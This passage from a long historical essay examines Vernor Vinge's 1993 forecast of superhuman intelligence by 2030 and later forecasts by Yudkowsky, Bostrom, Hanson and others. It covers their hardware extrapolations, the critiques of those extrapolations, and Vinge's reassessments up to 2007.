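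The brain's computing power remained uncertain long afterwards. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts. Carlsmith concludes in a shorter summary that 10^15 operations per second is more likely than not enough. That is a hundred times Moravec's figure and would delay parity by ten years in the 18-month example. It is much further from the estimate of ten orders of magnitude, which even for a Cray 2 would mean 10^19 operations per second.

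Adding ten to forty years to 1992 puts parity between 2002 and 2032, very close to Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030. But Vinge didn't make this calculation himself. He discussed the workshop later in the paper, when he considered whether the Singularity might never happen, and he didn't connect it with his dates.

The two ranges also describe different events, because Vinge expected machines to wake up some time after parity. If software took another ten years, the range of 2002 to 2032 would become 2012 to 2042, and its last twelve years would fall outside his window. With that delay, AI could arrive by 2030 only if parity came by 2020. Vinge may have expected parity fairly early, a short delay, or success by one of the other routes first.

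### Platt's complaint about "thirty years"

Charles Platt, who wrote *The Silicon Man*, had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. For example, American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* quotes Minsky's 1967 prediction that people would substantially solve the problem of creating AI "within a generation". By 1982 Minsky was calling it one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

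The date meant by "within thirty years" depends on when someone says it. A person who said it in 1963, 1978 and 1993 would have meant 1993, 2008 and 2023, and could keep repeating it indefinitely without appearing to change the forecast. Vinge called this a "relative-time ambiguity" and avoided it by giving his window in calendar years, which a reader can check without knowing when he wrote the sentence.

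Giving calendar years didn't answer the other part of Platt's complaint, that enthusiasts had a bad record. Good had given calendar years too. Vinge needed a reason to think 1993 was different from 1963, and the best one available was hardware. When Good was drafting his paper in 1963, a machine would have needed at least five million units to match the brain, running at a speed he didn't expect until 1980. By 1992 most people at the workshop thought parity with the brain was no more than forty years away. Vinge didn't make this comparison, but his argument from the hardware trend suggests it.

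By the same argument, Vinge could not keep forecasting "thirty years" indefinitely. He believed that a steady trend was closing a gap, so his expected wait should have fallen by about one year every year. If he had still said thirty years in 2003, he would have had to explain which part of the argument had gone wrong. A forecaster who thinks of AI as a lucky discovery could reasonably say "thirty years" in every decade, because if an event has a one in thirty chance of happening each year, the average wait is thirty years however long people have waited.

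### 2023 or 2030?

The paper gives two different late dates, 2023 and 2030. Its abstract, written in 1993, says that people will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", and that the human era will end shortly afterwards. The main text also uses thirty years, but for the creation itself rather than the means. Two sentences later, it gives a window that ends in 2030.

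These statements are compatible, because Vinge believed the first and would only have been surprised if the second had proved wrong. He could honestly have written both if, for example, he gave the event a 5 per cent chance of occurring before 2005, 70 per cent from 2005 to 2023, 15 per cent from 2024 to 2030, and 10 per cent later or never. An arrival in 2027 would then have been later than he expected, but not very surprising. These percentages are only an illustration, since he attached no probability to "surprised". Treating 2023 as his deadline makes the forecast stricter than his window, while citing only 2030 leaves out that he thought the event most likely to occur by 2023.

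Vinge also wrote that he would sometimes be more comfortable regarding these events from a thousand years away "instead of twenty". Twenty years from 1993 is 2013, a little before the middle of his window. He probably meant twenty as a round number, but it suggests that he wasn't thinking mainly of the late 2020s.

The wording of the window leaves another small gap. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event occurred after 2030, which strictly doesn't cover the possibility that it never occurs. But he had just said, unconditionally, that he believed it would happen within thirty years. If no entity of greater-than-human intelligence existed by the start of 2031, that would count against his forecast, whether or not one appeared later.

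Vinge also quoted Good's 1965 forecast, which was then twenty-eight years old and a clear example of what Platt was complaining about. He didn't comment on its end-of-century deadline, though fewer than eight years of the century remained and his own window opened four years after it ended. Every ultraintelligent machine is an entity of greater-than-human intelligence, so Good's event can't come before Vinge's. Since Vinge would have been surprised to see his own event before 2005, he must have thought Good's very unlikely by the end of 2000. But he criticised Good only for not pursuing the "most disturbing consequences" of the runaway.

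### How the forecast could fail

Vinge admitted that the Singularity might never happen, and tried to imagine what people would see in that case. He began with two well-known critics of machine intelligence, the philosopher John Searle and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, but mentioned their arguments without explaining them.

In a 1980 paper, Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a book of rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. By following the rules, he gives sensible written answers to questions in Chinese without understanding any of them. Searle concluded that running a programme is not enough for understanding. Even if he was right, a computer that understood nothing, in Searle's sense, might still design better computers, and an intelligence explosion needs only the designs. Vinge conceded more than he had to when he wrote that we might never see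 a Singularity if Searle's critique was valid.

Penrose's argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) would be a more serious objection, because it concerns what computers can achieve. He held that mathematicians can recognise truths that a fixed set of rules can't prove, so human thought must involve something that no computation can reproduce. If he was right, conventional computers might never equal the best human minds at everything. But this applies only to the first of Vinge's four routes and perhaps part of the second. A person who works with a computer, or whose brain biologists have improved, would still have any ability that computers lack.

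Vinge worried that the Singularity might never come if neurons were far more powerful than most people believed. In the 18-month example, closing a gap of ten orders of magnitude would take until 2042, and he thought the hardware trend would not continue that long by itself. Engineers need better tools to design more complicated chips. If computers did not become intelligent enough to take over more of this work, he expected the performance curves to begin to level off in the early 2000s.

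If computing power had doubled every 18 months from 1992 and stopped growing in 2003, it would have risen about 160-fold. If computers had started ten orders of magnitude short of the brain, they would still be about sixty million times too weak. Had they started three orders short, the remaining gap would be only a factor of six, which people could overcome by joining several machines together or accepting a slower mind. A levelling off would therefore be an insurmountable obstacle only if the brain is much more powerful than the optimists at the workshop believed.

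In this future, people would have very powerful hardware that they couldn't improve further, and nothing would ever "wake up". Vinge thought that people would probably see it as a golden age, and that progress would end. The biologist Gunther Stent had predicted something similar in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), though he allowed that transhuman intelligence would upset his prediction.

This failure condition is useful because people could check by about 2010, rather than 2030, whether hardware had levelled off. Continued growth would rule out the particular sequence of events that Vinge described, but it would not show that the Singularity was coming.

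Vinge paid much less attention to the possibility that people would get the hardware but never manage the software. In 1993 he treated software as a cause of delay, and he called that possibility the strongest argument against the Singularity only in the notes to the 2013 reprint.

Vinge also didn't think that governments could prevent it. He argued that the economic, military or artistic advantage of every advance in automation is so large that a country that forbids one only ensures that someone else gets it first. This is a good reason to expect work to continue somewhere, but it doesn't show that the pace would stay the same. Restrictions that slowed research by ten years could easily push the event past 2030, and so could a major war. Vinge had treated nuclear war as the obvious exception in his 1983 column, but he made no allowance for one in his 1993 window.

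### The symptoms he expected beforehand

Vinge expected that if the Singularity was coming, symptoms would build up through the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. Critics of machine intelligence would continue to get good press for a while, since hardware would still be weaker than a brain. A lack of intelligent machines before hardware matched the brain was therefore no evidence against his forecast. Similarly, early disappointments did not count against Good's forecast, because it depended on reaching a critical size.

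Vinge expected automation to replace people in higher and higher-level jobs. Programmes for symbolic mathematics and computer-aided design had already removed much of the drudgery from technical work. He thought a smaller, more elite part of humanity would do the truly productive work, and that long-standing predictions of technological unemployment would come true.

Vinge expected science fiction writers' difficulty in imagining the future to spread to other creative people. He had heard comic book writers worry about how to produce spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce anything visible. He also expected new ideas to spread faster, and even radical ones to become commonplace quickly. When he began writing, an idea might take decades to reach the wider culture, but by 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months. He conceded that he might just be losing his imagination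 with age. The magazine version leaves out the comparison between decades and eighteen months.

Most of these symptoms would be only weak evidence, because ordinary technical progress could cause them too. Suppose computers have a 90 per cent chance of taking over many skilled jobs if a Singularity is approaching, and a 60 per cent chance if it isn't. Under Good's method of weighing evidence, seeing this happen should multiply the odds of a Singularity by only 1.5, which would move someone from even odds to 60 per cent. The hardware curve in the early 2000s would be stronger evidence, since Vinge expected it to look different in the two cases.

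No one could tell the year from the symptoms. Vinge thought the event that set off the runaway would probably surprise people, perhaps even the researchers responsible. He imagined them protesting that all their previous models had been "catatonic" and that they were "just tweaking some parameters".

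## How later singularity forecasts used Good and Vinge, 1996 to 2005

Several people who took up Vinge's idea in the 1990s belonged to the Extropians, an online group of libertarian technological optimists. The Effective Altruism Forum post *a double feature on the extropians* names Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson among the group's prominent members.

A forecaster could take three things from Good and Vinge: the argument for an intelligence explosion, the method of extending a hardware trend until computers match the brain's computing power, and the date. Similar dates don't by themselves show borrowing, since forecasters who extend the same trend to the same estimate of that power will get the same date.

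### Yudkowsky's ever shorter doublings

Yudkowsky announced his essay *Staring into the Singularity* on 18 November 1996 in *Sites*, a message to the Extropians' email list. He wanted to stress how incomprehensible any being smarter than people would be, and he urged readers to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. Twirlip of Greymist (1996), a pseudonymous member of the list, quotes a message in which Yudkowsky said he first met the idea of the Singularity in Vinge's postscript to "Bookworm, Run!" Hanson (1998) quotes a later passage in which Yudkowsky wrote that Vinge's account was correct but needed a specific model before people could debate it.

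Yudkowsky's essay contained a simple model of this kind. Vinge had expected each generation of machines to arrive sooner than the last, but he gave no rate. Yudkowsky supplied one by asking what happens when computers do the research that makes computers faster. The blogger Laurel Papworth quotes the essay's opening in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (2005). The reasoning has three steps:

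1. Computing speed doubles every two years.
2. Researchers produce these doublings, so each one takes two years of work.
3. Once the researchers are computers, doubling their speed lets them do two years' work in one.

The first doubling after machines match human researchers therefore takes two years, the next one year and the one after that six months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, by the same sum as in Solomonoff's paper. Unlike Solomonoff's growth, which required a budget for more and more machine researchers, Yudkowsky's comes from speed alone.

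The essay's arithmetic led to different dates at different times:

| Version | What happens | Date |
|---|---|---|
| A short form of the argument, November 1996 | The Singularity | About 2025 |
| The essay as Hanson quoted it in September 1998 | Computers reach human equivalence | About 2035 |
| The essay as Papworth quoted it in October 2005 | "The numbers match" | 2021 |

The short form appears in *Nanotechnology*, a message that Yudkowsky apparently wrote. It puts the brain at 10^17 operations per second and the computers of the time at 10^12, with speed doubling every eighteen months. Closing this 100,000-fold gap takes 16.6 doublings, or twenty-five years, so computers would match the brain in 2021. With eighteen-month doublings, the infinite series takes three years instead of four, which puts the Singularity in 2024, close to the stated date. The 2021 in the later version is therefore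 probably the year computers match the brain, with the Singularity a few years afterwards.

None of these dates was really a forecast. The message containing the short form also called the arguments "totally implausible". In 1998 Yudkowsky explained that he had meant the doublings only to illustrate positive feedback, because nobody could justify extending an eighteen-month doubling time forever. He also thought the model omitted too much, including nanotechnology and improvements in the quality of thought. He believed that with a project on the scale of the wartime atomic bomb programme, he could probably build a superhuman researcher within ten years on a large part of the existing Internet, without waiting for hardware parity.

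Yudkowsky endorsed Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030, writing in 1998 that it "was exactly my own guess" and that the year 2005 on his T-shirts was a target. He didn't say whether he had made the guess before reading Vinge. He later declared everything he had written up to 2002 completely obsolete.

Other members of the list attacked the model immediately. Hanson (1996) replied that computer power isn't the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a better argument for measuring doublings in subjective years. Leitl (1996) rejected even the model's first step, because he thought computers had already entered a "saturation zone", with memory bandwidth hardly rising, and that progress would come in jumps.

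Hanson returned to the point in 1998 with some evidence. The human population had tripled since 1930 and far more people worked on computers, but the doubling time had not shortened to match, and no one would expect twice as many researchers next year to halve it. This counts more heavily against Solomonoff, who assumed that progress is proportional to the number of researchers, than against forecasts based on faster thinking, because a larger community may duplicate work, while a team that thinks twice as fast finishes its thinking in half the time.

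But researchers also have to wait for physical work, such as making chips. If a doubling takes eighteen months of thought and six months to manufacture the new chips, and only the thought speeds up, the first three doublings would take 24, 15 and 10½ months, and later ones would approach six months instead of zero. After four years, when Yudkowsky's series reaches infinity, computers would be just under eight times as fast as at the start.

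### Bostrom's range for the hardware

Bostrom worked out a hardware forecast much more carefully than Vinge or Yudkowsky had. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998), written in 1997, outlined "the case for believing" that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. He defined a superintelligence as a mind that far outdoes the cleverest people in nearly everything, including science, general wisdom and social skills. This is close to Good's ultraintelligent machine, although Bostrom's superintelligence could also be made of cultured brain tissue. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not single intellects and are worse than one person at many things; you can't have a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example.

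He estimated the brain's power in two ways. The higher figure came from multiplying its parts:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits = 2.5 × 10^17

He rounded this to 10^17 operations per second. He thought the true figure could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often fire together just to make a signal stand out from the noise. For the lower figure he used Moravec's comparison of the retina with computer vision, which by 1997 gave 10^14 operations per second for the whole brain.

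The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. Bostrom took eighteen months as the standard doubling time, but recent data suggested that it might have fallen to twelve. This gave four dates for parity:

| Brain's power (operations per second) | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 2004 | 2008 |
| 10^17 | 2015 | 2024 |

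The dates in the second row fit the unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10^17. Reaching it takes 17.35 doublings, which would finish in 2015 at the faster rate and around the start of 2024 at the slower one. Using exactly 10^17 would give dates one or two years earlier.

These dates apply to the world's best supercomputer. Bostrom thought that AI laboratories might wait up to ten more years for a machine that powerful. Adding ten years to the latest date gives 2034, almost exactly the end of the first third of the century, though he didn't say that he chose his deadline this way.

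Bostrom himself raised the two main doubts about the table. He thought Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer power, had little predictive value beyond about 2012. The trend might well continue after that, but forecasters would have to argue from what was physically possible, which would not give them dates. Both dates in the second row are later than 2012, so by his own standard the table supports them only weakly.

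He also saw that 10^14 might be enough only for people who already understood the brain well, because they would have to replace each group of about 1,000 neurons with a simpler component that does the same job. If engineers could learn how to do this only by first building a whole brain neuron by neuron, the first human-level machine would need close to 10^17, and the dates in the first row could not be used to predict when it would arrive.

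### Software that learns like a child

Vinge's 1993 paper said little about how anyone would write the software. Bostrom considered in detail the route of copying the brain's basic principles and letting the machine learn as a child does. He thought that programs like Cyc, which a team had filled with facts by hand for over a decade, would not persuade sceptics. Besides hardware, a learning machine would need rich sensory input, the right learning rules and a suitable initial structure.

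Cameras, microphones and robot limbs could already provide the input. He doubted that backpropagation, the usual way to train artificial neural networks, would work on more than a few thousand neurons, but engineers later used it to train networks with billions of connections. He had more hope for Hebbian learning, on which Good had built his 1965 theory, and guessed that the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules.

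The initial structure worried him most. If every mental ability depended on its own complicated inborn circuit, copying the brain might be hopeless. But several experiments suggested that the cortex is flexible. When researchers redirected visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that region became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. Children can often recover from quite large injuries to the cortex because other areas take over.

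Bostrom concluded that people might need to discover only a small amount about the brain's design. The experiments are good evidence that different areas of cortex can do one another's work, which makes a separate inborn circuit for each ability unlikely. They give much less reason to think that the shared design is easy to find. Bostrom noted that whales have larger cortices than people but no comparable language or abstract thought. He suggested that a simple difference could explain this, perhaps an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships. If so, an engineer who didn't know about that difference could build a complete cortex that still lacked humanlike language and abstract thought.

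He dated the necessary neuroscience to 2012, which he called "a wild guess". He noted that computational neuroscience had hardly existed fifteen years earlier and that better instruments were on the way. These are reasons to expect progress, but they don't show how much work remained. Like Vinge's, his forecast was precise only about hardware, and the arrival date also depended on a neuroscience date that had almost no support.

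Bostrom had a better answer than Vinge to the complaint that AI enthusiasts had been wrong for decades. He quoted Moravec's explanation that AI researchers had used computers of roughly the same power, about a million instructions per second, since the 1960s. Computers had become cheaper, but budgets had fallen just as fast, from $10 million machines in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Researchers' machines then began to get faster, and by 1997 a personal computer was over a hundred times as fast as the earlier ones. If Moravec was right, decades of disappointment were to be expected, because the machines had only the power of an insect's brain. His explanation removes one reason for pessimism, but the software might still have been too hard even with better machines.

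### What Bostrom shared with Vinge

Bostrom didn't name Good or Vinge in the body of his paper, so any influence has to be inferred from its contents. He made their basic argument, that AIs would help build better AIs. He used the term "weak superintelligence" for a mind like a human's but faster, which is almost Vinge's "weakly superhuman". Bostrom and Vinge both used Moravec's work on the brain and expected economic and military competition to overcome attempts to stop the research. By 1998 Bostrom certainly knew Vinge's idea well, because he wrote a commentary on it.

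Bostrom did his own calculation. Unlike Vinge, he started from a particular supercomputer, made a second estimate of the brain's computing power from its synapses, and stated his doubling times. Their dates agree partly because both men relied on the same trend and the same roboticist.

### The postscripts

Bostrom added four postscripts to the paper between 1998 and 2008. The first two reported that hardware was on schedule or slightly ahead. In 2000 he also proposed measuring the computing power that a fixed sum could buy, because new machines were gaining speed mainly by using more processors.

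By October 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, more than Moravec's estimate for a brain. The record for computing speed had risen 173-fold in just under eight years, doubling about every thirteen months, which was close to the faster of Bostrom's two rates. Bostrom reported no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. The lack of one didn't refute his forecast, because hardware was still far below his higher estimate of the brain's computing power and he had allowed until 2012 for the neuroscience.

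The 2005 postscript also gave a higher possible hardware requirement. The new Blue Brain project planned to simulate neurons in much more detail, and simulating a whole brain at that level of detail would take about 2 × 10^19 operations per second. By Bostrom's method, supercomputers would reach this speed between 2022 and 2030. He regarded the requirement as a possible upper bound, because a cruder simulation might work just as well.

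In the last postscript, from March 2008, Bostrom explained that by outlining "the case for" superhuman AI he hadn't meant to deny that there was a case against it. All things considered, he gave superintelligence less than a 50 per cent chance by 2033. Citing the 1997 abstract as a prediction for the first third of the century therefore overstates his confidence.

Bostrom also differs from both earlier forecasters in this. Good had put the probability of success by his deadline above one half, and Vinge would have been surprised by failure. Bostrom's event is somewhat harder to achieve than Vinge's, so he might have given Vinge's a better chance. Still, he clearly took the possibility that it would happen later, or never, much more seriously than Vinge did.

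### The 1998 discussion of a sudden change

In 1998 Hanson invited thirty-four people to criticise Vinge's idea. Thirteen sent comments, Vinge answered each of them, and in September anyone could join a two-week discussion on the Extropians' mailing list. Hanson (1998) lists the people he invited in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. They included Good, Moravec and Minsky, none of whom commented. Hanson began his own comment with Good's 1965 forecast and treated Vinge's essay as an elaboration of it. He quoted Good's deadline, which was then less than three years away, but did not remark on it.

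Most of the commentators accepted that machines would eventually surpass people. They mainly doubted that the change would be sudden or that nobody could foresee what came after it.

Hanson argued that people make the easiest improvements first, so each further gain in intelligence may be harder to achieve. Average scores on intelligence tests had risen greatly over the century, but at a steady rate. For decades, computers had made engineers much more capable without accelerating Moore's law, because chips had become harder to design. A faster or smarter workforce might therefore give the economy a single large boost and leave its growth rate about the same.

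Vinge defended the idea of a sudden change mainly by analogy. Animals adapt slowly, through natural selection, while people can try out possibilities in their heads. Computers would run such simulations faster still, so he expected progress to speed up again. Hanson took this to mean that faster processors bring faster progress, and thought the history of growth was evidence against it. Growth had accelerated enormously over the past hundred thousand years although brains ran no faster, and in the past century computers had become vastly faster with little effect on growth. Hal Finney, another member of the list, replied that computers might still have been too weak to matter, and could have a large effect once their total power exceeded that of all human brains. Hanson answered that even if the economy then grew as fast as computing power was growing, it would double about every two years.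 That would be extraordinarily fast for an economy, but much slower than a transformation in days or months.

The philosopher Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", because even a superfast mind would have to wait for experiments, find money and get slower people and companies to cooperate. Businesses had owned computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, since they first had to reorganise their work. More also pointed out that people already had human-level intelligence and had not yet built anything smarter. He thought large improvements beyond human level might take years, decades or even centuries. Vinge still expected the transition to be "superfast", though he hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer. He agreed with the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford that nothing would literally become infinite.

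Alexander Chislenko questioned the hardware method. If people could now model the intelligence of a small insect, he wrote, then a million times the computing power would give them only "a lot of very fast insects". Vinge answered that hardware deserved special attention because there was a plausible connection between powerful computers and superhuman intelligence. But elsewhere in his replies he imagined a law that would make Chislenko right, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", by which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each tenfold increase in power would then add the same fixed amount. Exponential growth in hardware would produce only slow, steady progress in software, so a forecast could be right about when hardware would reach parity and still be far wrong about when machines would reach that level of intelligence.

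Vinge didn't claim that this law was true, but he thought it was the most likely obstacle to the Singularity and suggested how to tell whether it applied. He would bet that the law held if large systems kept failing and programmers still tried to specify everything in advance. If programmers turned to less predictable, biological methods, the Singularity was probably coming, and within ten or fifteen years (by 2008 or 2013) people might best describe the most powerful systems in animal terms.

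Bostrom objected that if nothing about the world after the singularity were knowable, people would have no reason to try to make it turn out well. He thought they could predict a good deal about it from the values that creators gave their machines. Hanson rejected Vinge's comparison of people with goldfish because people, unlike goldfish, can think abstractly and reason about minds very different from their own. Vinge kept his intuition that superhumans would be unknowable, but admitted that he found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. In his replies he claimed only that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past.

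The arrival date almost disappeared from the discussion. Vinge now said that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for "another few years", a claim nobody could check. In a 1996 essay attached to his replies, he wrote that computers would probably reach superhuman power "within the next thirty years". He was summarising his earlier argument, but thirty years from 1996 is 2026, whereas the same phrase had meant 2023 in 1993. He had earlier given calendar years to try to avoid this ambiguity.

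On 15 September Vinge also ranked the possible outcomes. He put a very sudden takeoff first and a failure to reach the Singularity, because people never learned to manage complex software, second. He gave no probabilities, so the ranking doesn't contradict his 1993 forecast, but he treated failure as a serious possibility. Hanson ended his attempt in frustration. He concluded that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that big changes would follow superhuman intelligence, and that Vinge wasn't willing to defend his opinions about how soon or how fast.

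### How much the agreement is worth

Muehlhauser found that 18 of the 65 forecasts in one widely used collection came from a close group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, apparently the circle around the Extropians. Together with the earliest AI scientists and the people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012, they account for about 70 per cent of the collection, so similar forecasts in it may not be independent confirmation of one another.

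Members of this circle read and corrected one another's work. Bostrom thanked five people by name for help with his paper, including Hanson and Finney, and all five were on Hanson's invitation list the next year. People also join a group of technological optimists partly because they already expect great changes soon, so their forecasts could be similar even if nobody had copied anyone.

We can estimate how much this matters. Suppose that *n* forecasts are equally reliable and that their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if everyone makes the same mistake. The average of all of them is then as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasts:

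*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.2, 18 forecasts are equivalent to about four independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.5, to fewer than two. Nobody has measured the correlation for this group, but it was probably substantial. Most of the forecasters relied on Moore's law and a few estimates of the brain's computing power, and many assumed that software would follow soon after hardware. If software took thirty years longer, their forecasts would all be too early.

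Treating such forecasts as independent can make us far too confident. Suppose that, under Good's method of weighing evidence, each independent forecaster who expects superhuman AI by 2030 should raise our odds of it by a factor of 1.5. Eighteen such forecasters would multiply the odds by nearly 1,500, but two would multiply them by only 2.25.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who was not part of this discussion, forecast human-level machine intelligence for 2029 and the Singularity for 2045. Scott Aaronson's *The Singularity Is Far* discusses the 2045 date. Kurzweil used Vinge's word, and a site of Kurzweil's writings reprints Vinge's essay as *What is the Singularity?*. But he based his dates on his own exponential curves, and he put sixteen years between two events that Vinge expected to come close together. His forecast therefore doesn't depend on Vinge's window, though both rely on the same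 hardware trend.

The group's disagreements with Vinge may be more informative than its agreement with him, because its members had ample exposure to his views and several still rejected his prediction of a sudden transition. Bostrom, who published the most careful calculation, put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below one half.

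## Vinge's own reassessments, 2003 to 2008

Vinge hardly mentioned dates in the 1998 discussion, but he had not given up his window of 2005 to 2030. In 1997 the futurist Natasha Vita-More asked him whether he had changed his mind about when the Singularity might occur. *Remembering Vernor Vinge* reports that he said his estimates had not changed and that he would be surprised if it happened "before 2004 or after 2030". The 2004 was probably a slip for 2005. Vinge added that he didn't regard the Singularity as certain.

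### The comments of 2003

Vinge added comments to his 1993 essay in 2003, and the 2013 reprint includes them. About his forecast window, he wrote only, "I still think this time-range statement is reasonable." He gave no new calculation. He had not expected superhuman intelligence before 2005, so its absence in 2003 was no reason to change the dates.

Some of the comments mention developments since 1993 that offer little evidence about the date. Garry Kasparov had promoted chess matches between computer-assisted players, much like the teams Vinge had wanted tournaments to admit. Science fiction writers had acquired a "bag of tricks" for denying that superhuman machines were possible or for keeping them out of their plots.

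In his most important addition, Vinge wrote that his essay had missed the strongest argument against the Singularity, which was that people might never manage to write the necessary software. He repeated his half-serious logarithmic law from 1998, under which software would become only twice as effective if hardware went from a million units of power to a trillion. If hardware power doubled every 18 months, that would take thirty years, and the next doubling of software effectiveness would take another sixty. Each doubling would take longer than the last, unlike Solomonoff's, which became shorter.

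As in 1998, Vinge proposed watching people's progress with large software projects and biological methods. He gave no number for either, so two observers could easily disagree about how much progress had been made.

Vinge also distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff", which takes decades or perhaps more than a century. Either kind could fulfil his forecast, but if the transition lasted from 2020 to 2080, people might never agree on which machine or team was first.

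### What can happen to an exponential curve

In April 2005, a few months after his window opened, Vinge spoke to USENIX, an association of computer systems specialists. In the notes for *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, he advised his audience not to trust any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", or any single grand projection. This is awkward for his own forecast, which he had based largely on one extrapolated trend. He recommended working out several credible scenarios and watching for symptoms of each. His own four were:

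| Scenario | Hardware trend | What causes the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The Machines Stop | Exponential growth, then collapse | Semiconductor chips fail almost everywhere |
| Legacy Software Forever | Exponential growth that levels off | Engineers run out of ideas, or programmers can't manage more complexity |
| The Technological Singularity | Exponential growth that lasts long enough | People create their superhuman successors |
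| Ubiquitous Law Enforcement | Growth for at least a few more years | Malignant software makes pervasive control possible |

Vinge worried about a collapse because nearly everything had come to depend on semiconductors, some of them identical parts. An electromagnetic pulse attack was one obvious threat. He thought software alone probably wouldn't cause a complete failure as long as people used many different systems. As a precaution, he suggested encouraging hobbyists who build things without semiconductors.

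In "Legacy Software Forever", hardware and software reach an equilibrium. Programs become more bloated and bring less benefit, and enormous projects fail. Progress in physics and materials science then falters, so engineers can't make much better chips. Memory and other simple, regular structures might keep improving for a while. Vinge had set his novel *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) thousands of years after such an equilibrium, when programming has become partly a kind of archaeology.

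Nobody could tell from the hardware record in 2005 which of these futures was coming. A collapse might give no warning at all, and a levelling off could go unnoticed at first. Suppose growth follows the standard S-shaped curve, on which the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. If computing power doubles every 18 months at first, it still doubles about every 18.2 months at 1 per cent of the ceiling. Nobody would notice that difference, yet within ten years of that point growth would fall to half its original rate.

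In a 2005 talk, Vinge called the Singularity "the most likely of the non-disasters". That September, in his talk for Accelerating Change 2005, he described it as "not at all a sure thing" but still the most likely non-catastrophic scenario. He had added ways for the forecast to fail, but both talks also include a route to the Singularity that he had not listed separately in 1993, in which vast numbers of small networked processors, built into everyday objects, together become superhuman.

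### Still on track

*Reason* magazine interviewed Vinge in the weeks after a 2006 conference and published the interview in 2007 as *Superhuman Imagination*. He said he thought the forecast was still on track. He repeated both ends of the window and said of his claim that the Singularity would not come before 2005, "I'll stand by that!" He also said it might not happen at all.

Vinge ranked three things that might prevent the singularity. He considered a physical disaster the most likely, above all nuclear war between states. He thought it less likely that people would never work out how to connect the parts of a mind, whatever their hardware, and less likely still that they had badly underestimated the brain's computing power. In 1993 he had written mainly about the brain's computing power and had not mentioned war, so his ranking of the obstacles had changed much more than his forecast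 date.

When asked what had turned out differently since 1993, Vinge said the most intriguing trend was the growing interaction between people, networks, computers and databases. He also thought computers were now plausibly comparable in power to the brains of some animals, which made it easier to have useful discussions about machine awareness.

### The Age of Failed Dreams

On 15 February 2007 Vinge gave a talk to the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. He believed that a Singularity would make long-term planning impractical, so his notes for the talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), described futures without one. He wrote that he still considered a Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome.

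Vinge began with a stricter definition than in 1993. The Singularity would now come from creatures "who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". This is close to Good's ultraintelligent machine, except that people could also become such creatures. A machine that outdid every scientist but wrote mediocre novels might count as a greater-than-human intelligence under the 1993 wording but would not meet this definition.

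Vinge called the period after a failed Singularity the "Age of Failed Dreams". It would start with software projects meant to exploit more powerful hardware. These would fail more and more spectacularly, until no amount of money could disguise the failures and the only option was to abandon the projects. Demand for advanced hardware would then fall because nobody could use it properly, and manufacturers would slow down their improvements. Moore's law would fail even without an obvious physical limit. Strong AI would never arrive, and materials research would later stagnate too, partly because scientists had no new generations of computers to help them.

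The 2007 sequence weakens the original argument for the date. That argument relied on steady hardware growth, but in this sequence hardware growth depends on software to create enough demand to pay for the next generation of chips. A forecaster therefore could not assume that hardware would keep improving while programmers took an extra thirty years to catch up.

One step in this sequence is doubtful, though, because buyers might want faster chips for films, games or simple calculations on huge amounts of data, none of which requires much progress in managing complicated software. Vinge expected data storage to be among the last things to stagnate. A brain-like network consists largely of many copies of a simple part, so the hardware that improved for longest might be the kind such a network needed.

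Failed software projects are also weak evidence by themselves, because people had been complaining about them since the 1960s while hardware improved enormously. The Long Now Foundation's summary of the talk says that billion-dollar projects had already failed at the FBI, in air traffic control and at the American tax authority. Falling demand for better hardware would be stronger evidence, and Vinge had listed it among his symptoms in September 2005. He also expected that people in a future without a Singularity would still create software by conventional engineering, whereas he had told USENIX that in a future leading to one they would increasingly evolve, grow or train it.

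He imagined three long-term futures after the dreams had failed:

- In "A Return to MADness", environmental stress helps drive countries back to nuclear confrontation, and a war on one "bad afternoon" ends civilisation.
- In "The Golden Age", population falls peacefully, living standards become high everywhere and people have thousands of years to absorb what they know.
- In "The Wheel of Time", civilisation repeatedly suffers disasters and recovers from them.

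Vinge feared that "The Wheel of Time" was much more plausible than "The Golden Age", and urged people to build self-sufficient settlements in space as insurance. None of the three scenarios has a date, but he joked that in 2040, ten years after the end of his forecast window, "nerds in old-folks homes" would be wandering around asking where the Singularity was.

### "Signs of the Singularity"

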